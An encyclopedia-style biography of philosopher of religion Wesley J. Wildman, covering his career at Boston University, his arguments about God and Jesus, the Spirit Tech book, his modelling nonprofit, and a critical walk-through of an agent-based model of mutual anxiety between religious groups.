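# Wesley J. Wildman: philosopher of religion, theologian and computational modeller

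## Who is Wesley Wildman, and how did he come to hold posts in both theology and data science?

Wesley J. Wildman (born 1961 in Adelaide, South Australia) is a philosopher of religion, a Protestant minister and a builder of computer simulations. He has taught at Boston University since 1993 and is now a professor in both its School of Theology, a Christian seminary, and its Faculty of Computing and Data Sciences, which the university founded in 2019. The School of Theology's page, *Wesley J. Wildman*, lists him as Professor of Philosophy, Theology, and Ethics, and of Computing and Data Sciences, and as a Duan Family Faculty Fellow. The data science page, *Wesley Wildman*, lists him as the faculty's Chair of Faculty Affairs.

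Wildman's doctorate was in philosophy of religion, which uses argument to study religious claims and practices without assuming that any one religion is true. In the data science faculty he represents computational humanities, which applies simulation, data analysis and other computing methods to questions from philosophy, history, religion and the arts. Much of his own work in this field relies on agent-based models, computer simulations in which many simulated individuals follow set rules so that researchers can watch group-level patterns form. For example, a modeller might give each of several thousand simulated people an age, a religion and a rule for when they abandon it, then run the program through some simulated decades to see whether the population turns secular.

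Nearly all the detail about how Wildman moved from one subject to the next comes from him. In *From Dust-Mote Drifting to Living on Purpose* (Wildman, 2021), he told a meeting of fellow scholars of religion that his career had followed no grand plan and was "more like play than plan". On the *About* page of his personal website, he explains that he kept the talk light, because it came over Zoom after a long day of lectures, and stuck to life stories. The talk is a good source for what he remembers and how he sees himself, but there is no second account of some episodes, especially two contested votes, to compare with his.

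### Mathematics first

Wildman had planned to study music, but gave up the idea when playing the oboe began to give him migraines. He enrolled in mathematics at Flinders University in Adelaide instead, adding physics and computer science, and learned to program on punch cards and in assembly language. He also took a class in Biblical Hebrew at a seminary.

Wildman's most important teacher was Igor Kluvánek, a Slovak mathematician who taught the advanced track from first principles. His students proved the fundamental theorem of calculus and solved differential equations starting from no more than ten axioms. Kluvánek liked to have the class vote on questions, and Wildman often found himself alone on one side and was sometimes right. Twelve students began the track, and only Wildman finished it. He credits those classes with teaching him to examine assumptions before he knew that philosophy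 existed as a subject. Wildman (2025), in *Curriculum Vita*, dates his first degree to 1980 and a further year, with first-class honours in pure mathematics, to 1981. During that honours year he also worked full time as a mathematician, helping the Bureau of Statistics prepare for a census.

At 20 he moved to Sydney to start a PhD in mathematics at Macquarie University. He never finished it, and it is not listed on his CV. Friends in his residential college introduced him to philosophy, political theory and linguistics. A year later his supervisor took a post in Canberra and Wildman followed. At a conference there, a young visitor asked the supervisor a sharp question about extending one of the supervisor's theorems. The supervisor turned to Wildman and asked why he had never put that question to him. Wildman decided that he could perhaps get the degree but would never be a great mathematician,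 and left almost at once. He calls this both his greatest personal failure and his greatest personal success.

Wildman had a share in a software start-up during the doctorate he abandoned, and he continued to write software commercially, with interruptions, while he was a minister, a doctoral student and a professor. So he already had long experience of computing when he joined a data science faculty decades later.

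### Divinity and ordination

Back in Sydney, Wildman took a Bachelor of Divinity at the University of Sydney, finishing in 1985, and paid his way by teaching mathematics. The degree combined three years each of religious studies, Christian history and thought, and biblical studies in Greek and Hebrew. It also included his first philosophy classes, all in the analytic tradition, a mainly English-language style of philosophy that emphasizes logical precision. He took to it as he had taken to proofs. He once argued with a professor over a mistake in the logical form of an argument until the professor conceded.

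By then Kluvánek had also come to Sydney, to train for the Catholic priesthood, and Wildman visited him every couple of months. Wildman remembered Kluvánek's warning that "The transition from science to humanities can be a flight from rigor." He admits he has never quite lost his ambivalence about the humanities. He thinks that the best work is recognized in both cultures, but that the sciences weed out mediocre work sooner.

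Most of his fellow students were heading for ordination, and he decided to try for it too, in the Uniting Church in Australia, a union of three Protestant denominations. He had become a practising Christian at 15, in what he calls a non-spectacular conversion. But he was an odd candidate, because after years of testing the matter in prayer he had concluded that God was not the kind of thing that communicates. His position is now known as religious naturalism, the view that religious meaning and value are real but that no supernatural beings exist. One ordained friend told him that nobody with his worldview could become a minister in good faith, but most of the others he asked told him to go ahead.

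The presbytery, a regional church council, made the decision. Wildman told its members that he was a follower of Jesus and offered to serve if they wanted him. Some questioned him closely about the supernatural, others defended him, and after a private debate a majority voted for him. The candidate before him, who had told stories of miracles, had unanimous support. Wildman waited outside during the debate and heard only later how tense it had been.

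The church ordained him in 1986, and he served at Parramatta Uniting Church in Sydney until 1987. He loved preaching and presiding at baptisms and weddings, but he is fairly sure he was not very good at any of it.

### Berkeley

In 1987 Wildman moved to California for a PhD in philosophy of religion at the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley. He took almost all his classes in the philosophy department of the neighbouring University of California, which is a separate institution. Boston University's *Wesley Wildman* page lists his degree as "Religion, Berkeley", which a reader could mistake for a University of California degree.

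Those classes included everything taught by John Searle, a leading philosopher of language and mind. Searle stopped him on campus and urged him to leave the Graduate Theological Union and do a philosophy PhD under him. Wildman had hoped for Searle's help with a dissertation on religion, but Searle had no interest in the subject. Wildman declined, reckoning that a philosopher of religion would find it harder to get a job but would have far more freedom to choose what he studied. He still thinks he was right, because ranging as widely as he does would be "professionally almost unthinkable" for a philosopher of mind or language but is "no more than very peculiar" for a philosopher of religion. Of all the choices he describes, this one probably did the most to make a double appointment possible.

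Wildman read Martin Heidegger with Hubert Dreyfus, and through Heidegger he entered the continental tradition of European philosophy, which analytic departments often kept at a distance. He also read the American pragmatists, first William James and then John Dewey. Dewey's *Logic* confirmed his instinct that all inquiry, whatever its subject, has one underlying logic rooted in biology. On that view, the division between theology and computer science is administrative, and a scholar may work in both whenever a problem involves both.

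Huston Smith, the scholar of world religions, had a more personal influence. Wildman assisted in Smith's courses four times, and for three years he and two others met Smith weekly to argue about anything they liked. He says this was probably the most important educational process of his life. Smith believed in the perennial philosophy, the view that the great religious traditions share one core of truth, and tried hard to persuade them of it. Wildman was never fully convinced, and says he has never felt completely confident of any comprehensive worldview.

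Two other people at the Graduate Theological Union put his technical skills to use. Robert Russell, a physicist who taught theology and science, had him build a database for a programme on the two subjects. Claude Welch, his adviser and the institution's former president, involved him in a national review of Presbyterian seminaries, his first experience of social science research.

He continued his ministry throughout, serving as associate pastor of Piedmont Community Church, near Oakland, from 1988 to 1993. His dissertation, *The Quest for a Believable Jesus*, was on Christology, the branch of theology concerned with who Jesus was and why he matters. It was mostly a historical study of thinkers who had given up absolute claims about the significance of Jesus, and he expanded it into his first book as sole author. He received his PhD in 1993, held a short replacement post at Stanford, and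 joined Boston University the same year after his first on-campus interview led to an offer.

### A contested tenure

Boston University's School of Theology hired Wildman as an assistant professor in 1993, promoted him to associate professor in 1999 and made him a full professor in 2011. Wildman says the tenure decision, which gave him a permanent post, was far from ordinary, though his progression looks ordinary on paper.

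The outside reviewers and his department supported him for tenure, but the School of Theology's promotion and tenure committee voted unanimously against him. Wildman recalls that its members conceded his publications, teaching and service were good enough, but argued that someone with his theology did not belong in a Christian seminary and that tenuring him would damage the school. The dean, the philosopher Robert Neville, opposed the committee, and the university's committee and provost overruled it. Wildman bears no grudge. He says his colleagues voted their conscience knowing they would lose, and that he has tried to copy how graciously they accepted the result.

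Neville became a close friend and something of a teacher. As a new professor, Wildman joined the doctoral students in Neville's seminars on Charles Peirce, the founder of pragmatism. Neville also brought him into a group project comparing religious ideas across traditions, where Wildman represented the modern scientific approach to religion.

He later lost a fight over doctoral training in the scientific study of religion, which uses methods from fields such as psychology and evolutionary biology. For years he had also taught in the university's Graduate School, training doctoral students in this field. Then the Religion Department redesigned its PhD around subjects its own faculty could teach, and it had nobody in his areas. By 2021 his last two students in the field were writing their dissertations. He thought the department had every right to make the change but was making a strategic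 mistake. He did not think this training belonged in a divinity school, so he had moved it outside the university to the Center for Mind and Culture, a nonprofit he had co-founded.

### The Faculty of Computing and Data Sciences

In June 2019, Boston University's president, Robert Brown, and its provost, Jean Morrison, announced plans for a new academic unit in *Creation of the Faculty of Computing & Data Sciences* (2019). They wrote that students in every school wanted courses in computing and that researchers in every discipline could use it. A task force had recommended the unit to connect the existing departments with people anywhere in the university who worked with data. Brown and Morrison wanted it to be more open to collaboration than an ordinary school. They expected most of its professors to hold half an appointment there and half in a traditional school or college, an arrangement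 that suited people like Wildman.

The new faculty can award degrees and grant tenure, and it sits in the provost's office. The departments of computer science, statistics and computer engineering stayed where they were. According to Boston University's *Our History*, thirty founding members from across the university governed the faculty during a two-year start-up phase, mainly by overseeing recruitment and designing its programmes. Wildman was one of them, from 2020 to 2022. By 2025 the faculty had grown to more than fifty members from eleven schools and colleges, according to the university's *About CDS*.

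Wildman says the new faculty appointed him for his work in computational humanities and computational social science, and for his research on the ethics of new technologies. The people in charge already knew him. Azer Bestavros, the computer scientist whom the university chose to lead the faculty, had been founding director of its Hariri Institute for Computing, and Wildman had sat on that institute's steering committee since 2019.

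His own reasons for joining were practical. In Boston University's *Professor Wesley Wildman Named to New BU Faculty of Computing & Data Sciences*, he said he was most energized by applying computational methods to "urgent and seemingly intractable human problems", naming the integration of immigrants, extremist religious violence, the commercial exploitation of children and the social consequences of climate change. He also looked forward to representing the computational humanities. He had expressed similar interests around 2017 in Boston Voyager's *Meet Wesley Wildman of Center for Mind and Culture in Kenmore Square*, where he complained that academic departments make it hard to work on problems that cut across them and described simulation as using a virtual complex system to understand a real one. The appointment also gave him back a place inside the university to train doctoral students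 in scientific and computational work, which he had lost with the religion PhD, though he does not draw the connection himself.

In 2021 he joined the five-person executive leadership team of CDS, whose members had roughly the standing of associate deans. Boston University's *Executive Leadership Team Ready for the Next Chapter of CDS* records that he had by then worked on two rounds of faculty hiring, drafted guidelines for ethical computing and identified people at the university who could bring computational methods to the humanities, arts and social sciences. Since 2023 he has chaired faculty affairs, a role that includes chairing the committee that reviews professors midway to tenure.

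In December 2024 Wildman and the computer scientist Mark Crovella became the first two Duan Family Faculty Fellows. (Wildman's CV dates the fellowship from 2025.) A gift from the Duan family pays for the fellowships, which fund research and teaching. In return, fellows mentor junior colleagues and help with tenure reviews. Wildman planned to spend some of the money on large surveys of how technology has changed the way people form their ethical values. Boston University's *BU's "Changemakers"* describes the ceremony, where Bestavros called the two men "cornerstones" of the faculty. As head of the unit, Bestavros was praising his own senior staff at an event to thank donors, so his remark is decent evidence of Wildman's standing inside the university but little evidence of how other philosophers or modellers rate his work.

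On his website, Wildman calls himself a "scholar-scientist" and a data scientist. Boston University says he studies "complex human systems", including their moral and spiritual side, and its School of Theology lists him among its Methodist faculty. In the 2021 talk he described himself as a follower of Jesus, a student of the Buddha and "an atheist regarding all divine beings", and said he uses the word God for the existential depths of reality. In June 2025 he listed a second PhD in progress, in the psychology of religion, at Flinders University.

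## What do his main books argue?

In most of his books, Wildman asks how much of a religious tradition people can honestly keep if they also accept modern science and take other religions seriously. He began with Jesus and later turned to God, human nature and religious experience.

### A modest Christ

In *Fidelity with Plausibility* (1998), Wildman recalls hearing a colleague preach on the incarnation, the Christian belief that God became human in Jesus, around Christmas 1986 at the Sydney church Wildman served. The colleague described a universe fifteen billion years old with more than a hundred billion galaxies, then declared that its creator had sent his only Son to this one planet to reconcile the universe to himself. Wildman admired the rhetoric but felt alienated from what was happening around him. He thought such a message could "neither convince nor even really inspire" most people.

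He concluded that an account of Jesus must be faithful to the classical Christian tradition, because that tradition is the reason anyone pays attention to Jesus, and must also be plausible given everything else people know. Wildman thinks only a "modest" account meets both requirements. In such an account, Jesus matters a great deal for religious life but is not the one complete and unsurpassable source of revelation and salvation. Wildman calls the view that Jesus is that source "absolutist".

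Wildman's reasons for finding the absolutist view hard to believe go back to Ernst Troeltsch, an early twentieth-century German theologian. Historians had questioned how much anyone can know about Jesus's life. Scientists had found a universe so old and so large that a single decisive event on one planet seemed odd. Psychologists and sociologists were studying religious commitment as a human phenomenon, and Christians had learned far more about other religions. Troeltsch responded by giving up any literal incarnation, a step Wildman thinks unnecessary. Wildman offers two later theologians as examples of modest views. John Hick saw Jesus as a man inspired by God, and John Cobb kept a form of incarnation by identifying Christ with a principle of creative transformation.

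More surprisingly, Wildman argues that the absolutist view also fails the test of fidelity. He holds that it is a distortion that came in with classical doctrine but was never essential to it. Sally Paddock of Boston University explains the argument in Liberal Evangelical's *Fidelity With Plausibility, by Wesley J. Wildman* (2020), a sympathetic review on the website of one of Wildman's own projects. By her account, he accepts that the creeds' writers may have thought in absolutist terms and argues only that their words do not require it. A traditional Christian could fairly answer that fidelity to a creed includes fidelity to what its writers meant.

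Wildman also admits that an absolute Christ gives churches something to rally around, and that a modest one might leave them unstable. He hoped that keeping the incarnation would help. In 2009 he and Stephen Chapin Garner published two books for churchgoers, *Lost in the Middle?* and *Found in the Middle!*, on how Christians can be both liberal and evangelical.

### A contest between ideas of God

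Wildman's main philosophical work is the six-volume Religious Philosophy series. He sets out its method in the first volume, *Religious Philosophy as Multidisciplinary Comparative Inquiry* (2010). He wants philosophers of religion, who have mostly argued for or against one kind of God, to compare ideas from every tradition and to draw on the sciences and humanities.

Wildman prefers to treat each worldview as a very large hypothesis and ask how plausible it is beside its competitors. He does not expect to prove any of them, and in *The Import of Physical Cosmology for Philosophical Cosmology* (2008) he calls it "a vain ideal" to infer the nature of ultimate reality directly from facts about the world. Comparing worldviews rarely produces a decisive winner, because defenders of a worldview can always decide that the criteria on which it does well matter most.

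Wildman's *In Our Own Image* (2017) applies the method to three classes of ultimacy model, his term for any account of what is most fundamental in reality, including accounts of God. Kevin Schilbrack, a philosopher of religion at Appalachian State University, laid out the book's argument in a 2018 review in *Reading Religion*, and Wildman commented underneath that the description was accurate.

Wildman starts by defining ultimate reality as whatever every being depends on for its existence and that itself depends on nothing else. This definition leaves open whether ultimate reality is anything like a person. He then sorts competing models of ultimate reality by how they answer that question instead of by religion.

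| Class of model | Central idea | Examples | Wildman's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agential being | Ultimate reality is God, a being with intentions who acts | Augustine, Aquinas, Maimonides, Ibn Sīnā | 44 |
| Subordinate deity | There is a person-like God, but something else is more fundamental | Zoroastrianism, Plato's *Timaeus*, process theology | 40 |
| Ground of being | Ultimate reality is the depth or source of everything, not a person who thinks and acts | The Dao, Plotinus, Spinoza, Paul Tillich | 53 |

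Next he asks why people picture gods as persons. People in every culture have believed in invisible beings with purposes, usually without any theory of ultimate reality. Wildman calls this the "evolutionary default" and finds three habits in it. People explain events by the intentions of unseen agents, they want help with immediate problems, and they like memorable stories that bear on their own lives. He thinks the three classes of model developed as thinkers gave up some of these habits to gain plausibility. Asking about ultimate reality already takes people some way from immediate problems. Thinkers who drop supernatural beings also stop explaining events by hidden intentions. All three classes are harder to tell as stories, and ground-of-being models are the furthest from the default.

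Schilbrack describes the numerical scores as somewhat tongue in cheek, and they are close. Wildman thinks every model fails in the end, because ultimate reality is beyond what a mind can grasp, but that ground-of-being models get further than the others. He judges how far each one gets with a measure that penalises anthropomorphism, the habit of picturing ultimate reality in human terms. Ground-of-being models are the least anthropomorphic, so they ought to do well on it. Wildman shows his working so that readers can try weighting the criteria differently, which could reverse a nine-point lead.

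### The case against a personal God

The choice of measure therefore needs a good argument against picturing God as a person. Part of Wildman's argument is that evolutionary models, neuroscience, and experimental and developmental psychology all show that people invent supernatural agents and put them to religious use. He thinks belief in such agents loses plausibility once people notice this. But the evidence is about why people believe, and a personal God could exist even if humans were prone to imagine one. The evidence weakens the argument that so many believers cannot all be wrong more than it counts directly against a personal God.

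His moral argument, which he calls the Argument from Neglect, is more direct. He argues that nobody would call parents loving if they could easily save their child and did nothing, and that a personal God who lets innocent people suffer is not loving either. The argument works even if God is not all-powerful, since a God of modest abilities could, for example, have put a warning into the minds of people about to be swept away by a tsunami. Defenders of a personal God have replied that a God who intervened once would have to intervene every time, and that rational creatures could never develop in such an irregular world.

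On physics, Wildman concedes more to his rivals. In the 2008 article he discusses fine tuning, the discovery that many constants of nature have to be almost exactly what they are for life to be possible. Believers in a personal God can readily explain this by saying that someone designed the universe for life. They are also hard to refute, because a creation need not resemble its creator any more than a pot resembles the potter. But they would lose this evidence if there are many universes with different constants, as several physicists have proposed.

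Process theologians follow the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. Their God is part of nature, influences every event, and neither created the universe from nothing nor controls it. Wildman credits the process philosopher David Ray Griffin and others with showing that purely materialist atheism is inadequate, which he calls one of the great achievements of contemporary philosophy of religion. He thinks process theologians can adapt to most findings in physics, though with drawbacks. They could propose that God nudged the physical constants into place in the early universe, but physicists assume that the constants were already set by then. If there are many universes, a single process God would have to keep the information in each one separate from the rest, and Wildman fears that the changes needed to process theology would look ad hoc. Process theologians also cannot explain why the universe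 has its basic structure.

His own view is the least able to accommodate different findings in physics. If God partly consists of the deep structure of nature, physicists are in effect describing God, and evidence of deliberate design would seriously challenge the view. Wildman admits that its defenders have theological reasons for hoping that the constants could not have been otherwise. He also admits that believers in a supernatural God will regard it as atheism or pantheism, but he suspects that many scientists who reject theism already hold something like it without using the word God.

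Wildman intends to extend this comparison in volume three, *Science and Ultimate Reality*, but the book does not seem to have appeared. Wildman (2018) named it in *In Our Own Image Released by Oxford* as the one volume still to come, and in June 2025 he still listed it as in progress. In his description of the book, he concedes that the idea of God as a person is more popular in most contexts but says that the sciences tend, on the whole, to favour the ground of being, a claim the book is meant to establish.

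### The missing ethics

Wildman says that God, as the ground of being, supports every human decision equally. In a 2022 volume of essays on his work, Sarah Fredericks objected that he had no ethical system to go with his theology. Song (2024) reports in *As Ground of Being, God Favors Good Over Bad Choices* that Wildman acknowledged the gap. Wildman also explains in his reply to the 2022 essays why he has left it open. In his view, God is "morally unscaled to human interests and concerns", so people must find their own moral way. They can learn from reality only what consequences actions have, for example that someone who lies repeatedly will lose other people's trust. Wildman tries to live by the love Jesus taught and the compassion the Buddha taught, but on his own principles he cannot say that God favours either.

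Bin Song, a Confucian philosopher at Washington College who took a doctorate at Boston University, thinks Wildman gave up too soon. Aristotle, Spinoza, the Stoics and various Eastern thinkers all had something like a ground of being and tied it to ethics. Aristotle's God, for example, is a mind that everything else strives towards, so a human life is better the more it resembles that mind's activity. Song complains that Wildman compared these traditions' ethics less thoroughly than their accounts of ultimate reality. That objection is awkward for Wildman because comparison is his own method. He could still answer that a God who serves as the standard of a good human life is suspiciously well fitted to humans. Song also suspects that Wildman comes close to breaking his own rule when he writes about loneliness, intensity and bliss as experiences that can build virtue.

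Song's article appeared in an issue of the *American Journal of Theology & Philosophy* on Wildman's work, and Wildman answered the contributors there in "Four Thoroughbred Horses and a Deranged Donkey". His earlier *Response to Amesbury, Knepper, and Schillbrack* (2012) replied to three commentaries on his method.

Many of these critics are friendly. According to the bookseller Schweitzer Online, the volume in which Fredericks wrote, *Religion in Multidisciplinary Perspective* (2022), contains thirteen essays and a closing response by Wildman. The editors were LeRon Shults, Wildman's regular partner in computer modelling, and Robert Neville, the dean who had backed him for tenure. Song calls Wildman's efforts "monumental" and places him in a line from Aristotle through Spinoza to Tillich.

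### Human nature, experience and language

In the fourth volume, *Science and Religious Anthropology* (2009), Wildman applies his religious naturalism to human beings and argues that their religious quests are supremely valuable. In the fifth, *Religious and Spiritual Experiences* (2011), he similarly argues that these experiences arise in brains and bodies, that they can matter enormously, and that people can use technology to strengthen or control them.

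The sixth volume, *Effing the Ineffable* (2018), is a set of nine essays on how people talk about a reality they cannot describe. In one of his own attempts to talk about it, Wildman compares the way separate things come out of the ground of being to breaking pieces off an endless chocolate bar with no edges.

Erin Kidd, a theologian at St. John's University, reviewed *Effing the Ineffable* in *Reading Religion* in 2019. She admired the book's honesty and its argument that loneliness is a virtue, but found some of it flippant. Wildman ends a sensitive essay on suffering with a call "to love that which destroys even as it creates", and Kidd thought this a poor answer to the problem he had described so well. She also found that no women appear in the index, and that the bibliography has three times as many entries for Wildman's own work as for works involving a woman. Feminist theologians have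 done much of the Christian work on language about God, and the omission is serious because Wildman's method requires him to consult everyone.

Wildman takes up similar themes less formally in *God Is…* (2019), a book of meditations, and *The Winding Way Home* (2023), a work of fiction published by a press he founded.

### Spirit Tech

Wildman and Kate Stockly, then a doctoral student at Boston University, wrote *Spirit Tech* (2021), a book for general readers about engineering religious experience. They cover devices that stimulate the brain with electricity, magnetism, light or ultrasound, and neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by monitoring it. They also discuss worship in virtual reality, psychedelics such as ayahuasca and psilocybin, technology that links the brains of people meditating together, and AI spiritual guides.

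One of their cases is Shinzen Young, a meditation teacher with fifty years of practice, who said that ultrasound aimed at areas deep in the brain had produced one of the deepest states of his life. Salvo's *Spiritual Tech is the Future of False Religion* recounts that Young and Jay Sanguinetti, who co-founded the laboratory at the University of Arizona, were keeping the method away from investors until they had worked out its safety and ethics. Young's account is striking, but he helped develop the method, and his experience is little evidence of what a beginner would feel.

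Wildman and Stockly think such tools could bring many people the benefits of traditional practice in much less time. They judge whether an experience is authentic mainly by its effects on a person's life. Some people object that a real spiritual experience must be spontaneous. In Publishers Weekly's *STEM Meets Religion* (2020), Wildman replied that people who have prayed or meditated for years find "nothing spontaneous about their transformative experiences". Wildman and Stockly worry most that companies will exploit spiritual seekers for profit.

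Reviewers disagreed about the book's optimism. In his Presbyterian Outlook review, *Spirit Tech* (2022), the pastor Brandon Ouellette recommended the book to religious leaders. Salvo's reviewer trusted the authors' goodwill but thought powerful people would almost certainly abuse the technology.

Michał Borek (2021), of the Pontifical University of John Paul II in Kraków, raised a deeper objection in *Duchowość bez ducha* ("Spirituality without Spirit"). He found little fault with the neuroscience, though the selection of technologies struck him as random. He objected that Wildman and Stockly treat a change in the brain, or a feeling, as if it were the spiritual life itself. In religions with a personal God, Borek argued, the aim is a relationship with that God, and he found it puzzling that a Christian theologian should promote substitutes. Wildman's theology explains much of the disagreement.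 If God is not a person, there is no relationship of that kind for a headset to replace, and it is reasonable to judge an experience by its effects. A believer in a personal God will also want to know whether God was present in the experience.

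## What is the Center for Mind and Culture, and what did he build there with Shults and Diallo?

The Center for Mind and Culture is a Boston nonprofit that uses simulation and data analysis to study social problems. Wildman founded it with Patrick McNamara, a neuroscientist who has worked on Parkinson's disease, sleep and dreams. Wildman told Boston Voyager that they began discussing it in 2006 and set it up in 2007. They wanted to form teams of experts around particular problems.

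### One nonprofit, several names

At first the problems were mostly about religion, such as what happens in the brain during religious experiences, how religious violence begins and why unbelief spreads. The founders did this work as the Institute for the Biocultural Study of Religion. The Center for Mind and Culture's *IBCSR Directors* names Robert Neville, Wildman's former dean, as the third director.

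In 2011 McNamara, Wildman and the anthropologist Richard Sosis launched a journal, *Religion, Brain & Behavior*, for scientific studies of religion. According to Boston University, it rose to second among almost 600 religious studies journals on CiteScore, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's articles. That year Wildman and Sosis also published a simulation of how groups with costly beliefs and practices stay together.

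The nonprofit later took on health, history, policy and security. One of the new subjects, child trafficking, was personal for Wildman because the Australian government had taken one of his brothers from an Aboriginal family as a very young child. In 2019 Wildman and Khatera Alizada published an agent-based model that compared policies aimed at the demand for child sex trafficking with those aimed at the supply.

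Some biographies give 2016 as the Center's founding date, while Wildman's CV gives 2007. Both dates probably refer to the same nonprofit, and the later one probably marks its new name. In 2017 Wildman described it as the corporation "currently known as" the Center for Mind and Culture, and the Center calls the Institute an older organisation now embedded in it. The change of name was gradual. Gore, Lemos and colleagues (2018) still listed the Institute as Wildman's affiliation in January, but by October another of his papers listed the Center.

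The same thing seems to have happened in 2024, when the Center, a publishing house, a consulting arm called NexusSIM and a technology ethics project called DigEthix combined as Just Horizons Alliance. Impala's *Just Horizons Alliance* and Charity Navigator's *Center for Mind and Culture Inc* list the same tax number for both organisations, so the Alliance appears to be the 2007 corporation under another name. That would explain why Just Horizons Alliance (2025) says that Wildman founded the Center in 2007 and the Alliance later, but says at the foot of the same page that he founded the Alliance in 2007.

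The Alliance now has three branches, according to Just Horizons Alliance's *Person-centered ethics in the age of AI*. The Center does the research, the AI Ethics Index measures AI systems, and the Just Horizons Institute works on ethical vision and language.

Wildman's CV of June 2025 lists him as executive director of Just Horizons Alliance, but in August 2025 Janet Kang, who had run technology companies, took over that post and he became chief scientist. The Alliance's *Our People* page now lists Wildman as chief scientist, chief ethicist and publisher, and separately lists him on the board as founder and president.

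### The modelling partners

F. LeRon Shults is an American theologian and philosopher who became a professor at the University of Agder in Norway. He had written several books on why people believe in gods, drawing on evolutionary and cognitive research, and much of the psychology in the models came from his ideas. Saikou Diallo is a simulation researcher at Old Dominion University in Virginia, which has a specialist modelling centre. He knew how to design and test simulations, and his colleagues there, including Ross Gore and Christopher Lynch, did much of the modelling. Wildman's background let him work with both Shults and the modellers.

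Wildman, Shults and Diallo worked together on the Modeling Religion Project from 2015 to 2018. Some of the researchers were new to computing. In Boston University's *What Computer Modeling Can Tell Us about Religion*, Connor Wood, a postdoctoral fellow in religion, said, "I don't even like computers". The team had a custom-built machine that Wildman called "the Beast", and two postdocs had to squeeze in beside it until the Center moved to larger offices in 2017.

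Two more projects followed. Modeling Religion in Norway dealt with religion and immigration, and the Modeling Religious Change Project with how and why populations become more or less religious. Wildman lists these grants for the three projects:

| Project | Source of the money | Years | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modeling Religion Project | John Templeton Foundation | 2015–2018 | $451,958 |
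| Modeling Religion Project | Subcontract from the Boston VA Research Institute | 2015–2018 | $1,564,998 |
| Modeling Religion in Norway | Research Council of Norway | 2016–2019 | $1,383,796 |
| Modeling Religion in Norway | Subcontract from the University of Agder | 2016–2019 | $61,475 |
| Modeling Religious Change | Subcontract, John Templeton Foundation | 2020–2024 | $2,836,764 |
| Modeling Religious Change | Old Dominion University Research Foundation | 2020–2023 | $1,275,943 |

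A subcontract can pass on money from another grant, so adding up the rows could count some dollars twice. The Templeton Foundation, a charity that funds much of the research on science and religion, was the most frequent funder. The Doug and Gay Lane Foundation also gave $1.7 million between 2009 and 2024 for research, education and communication.

Diallo, Wildman, Shults and Andreas Tolk edited a book about their approach, *Human Simulation* (2019). They use the term for simulations of people with reasonably realistic minds, which engineers build with social scientists and humanities scholars. One chapter presents a model of how minorities integrate in a Western city.

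### Two groups and their fears

One of the team's best-documented models is about how two religious groups come to fear each other. In *A Generative Model of the Mutual Escalation of Anxiety Between Religious Groups*, Shults, Gore and colleagues (2018) studied when average anxiety rises in both groups at once. Wildman was one of the six authors. Diallo was not, but the paper cites his earlier work on the method used to analyse the results.

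The simulated people, or agents, live on a square grid and belong to either a majority or a minority. Each agent has:

- an anxiety level between 0 and 1, which starts at 0;
- four thresholds, which set how intense each kind of hazard must be before the agent notices it;
- a distance within which it can detect members of the other group;
- a "hyper-vigilance" threshold, the level of anxiety at which it looks for others to join in a ritual;
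- a network of friends, relatives or trading partners, all from its own group;
- two scores for religiosity.

Shults devised the two scores. "Anthropomorphic promiscuity" is the tendency to explain puzzling events by hidden, human-like beings. "Sociographic prudery" is the tendency to stick to the norms and rituals of one's own group. Someone can score high on one and low on the other. For example, a person might see spirits everywhere but care little about the rules of any congregation.

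At each step, an agent below its hyper-vigilance threshold may face four hazards. Natural hazards, such as earthquakes, and predators can strike anywhere. Social hazards (a member of the other group who seems threatening) and contagion hazards (one who seems ill) arise only when someone from the other group is close enough. The program draws an intensity for each hazard at random, and the agent perceives the hazard if the intensity reaches its threshold. Its anxiety *a* then changes to

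*a* + αβ(λ − *a*),

where α is always 0.05. For a perceived hazard, β and λ are both 1, so anxiety moves a twentieth of the way towards its maximum. Otherwise β is 0.1 and λ is 0, and anxiety falls by half a percent. An agent at 0.5 would rise to 0.525 after perceiving a hazard but fall only to 0.4975 after not perceiving one. The agent then jumps to a random place on the grid.

Once its anxiety passes the hyper-vigilance threshold, the agent stops facing hazards and looks for equally anxious members of its own group, first among its contacts and then among their contacts. If it finds enough of them, they hold a ritual. During the ritual, their anxiety slowly falls and both religiosity scores rise. The ritual ends when every participant's anxiety is below the threshold.

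Shults and colleagues ran the program 20,000 times for 250 steps each, varying the relative size of the groups, the intensity of the hazards and the agents' thresholds. Anxiety was rising in at least one group in about 24% of the steps. Most often it rose only in the minority, whose members were more likely to meet someone from the other group.

To find out when both groups became more anxious together, they borrowed a technique that programmers use to locate bugs. It scores a possible condition by how often mutual escalation occurs when the condition holds and how much of all mutual escalation the condition covers. For the longest escalations, which lasted nine steps, one condition reached the maximum score of 1. That condition required the majority to make up no more than 70% of the population, and the average social and contagion hazards both to be at least as intense as the agents' thresholds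 for them. Natural disasters and predators strike at random, so they seldom raise both groups' anxiety for several steps in a row.

### What the model can say about real conflicts

Shults and colleagues begin with two real conflicts. In the Indian state of Gujarat in 2002, a train fire that killed nearly 60 people, mostly Hindu pilgrims, set off three days of riots in which 1,000 to 2,000 people died, most of them Muslims. In Northern Ireland, more than 3,500 people died over almost three decades of conflict between Catholic and Protestant groups. The researchers plotted shootings by each side in Northern Ireland and marked periods of three years or more in which shootings by both sides increased.

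But they did not fit the model to either conflict. They did not base its group sizes or thresholds on Gujarat or Belfast, or test whether the simulated anxiety followed the course of the shootings. They say that their results cannot explain or forecast particular cases. Their evidence that the model is realistic is indirect. They built it from established psychological theories, including terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their worldview, and the conditions they found agree with earlier research on conflict. They found those conditions with a technique called "trace validation", which shows why the program behaved as it did but cannot show whether people behave the same way.

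The main result also follows closely from the rules. Agents can feel threatened by the other group only when they are near its members, and they move at random, so members of two groups of similar size will meet constantly. If most of those meetings count as threats, anxiety will rise on both sides. In Northern Ireland many Catholics and Protestants lived in separate neighbourhoods, and a model with segregated housing might behave differently. The result also depends on the chosen numbers. At an anxiety of 0.5, one perceived hazard adds ten times as much as one unperceived hazard removes, so if an agent perceived only one hazard in ten and never joined a ritual, its anxiety would drift towards about 0.53.

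Religion plays a smaller part in the model than the title suggests. Neither religiosity score appears in the equation for anxiety, even though, according to the theories behind the model, rituals bind people to their group and make them more anxious about outsiders. In the model, rituals raise the scores and calm the agents, and nothing in the equations lets higher scores raise anxiety. The anxiety equation would work just as well if the groups were supporters of two football clubs who calmed down by meeting in the pub. The researchers also report that religiosity tends to rise as anxiety falls, with a correlation of 0.51 for belief in hidden beings and 0.19 for group norms, but the ritual rule produces both changes at once.

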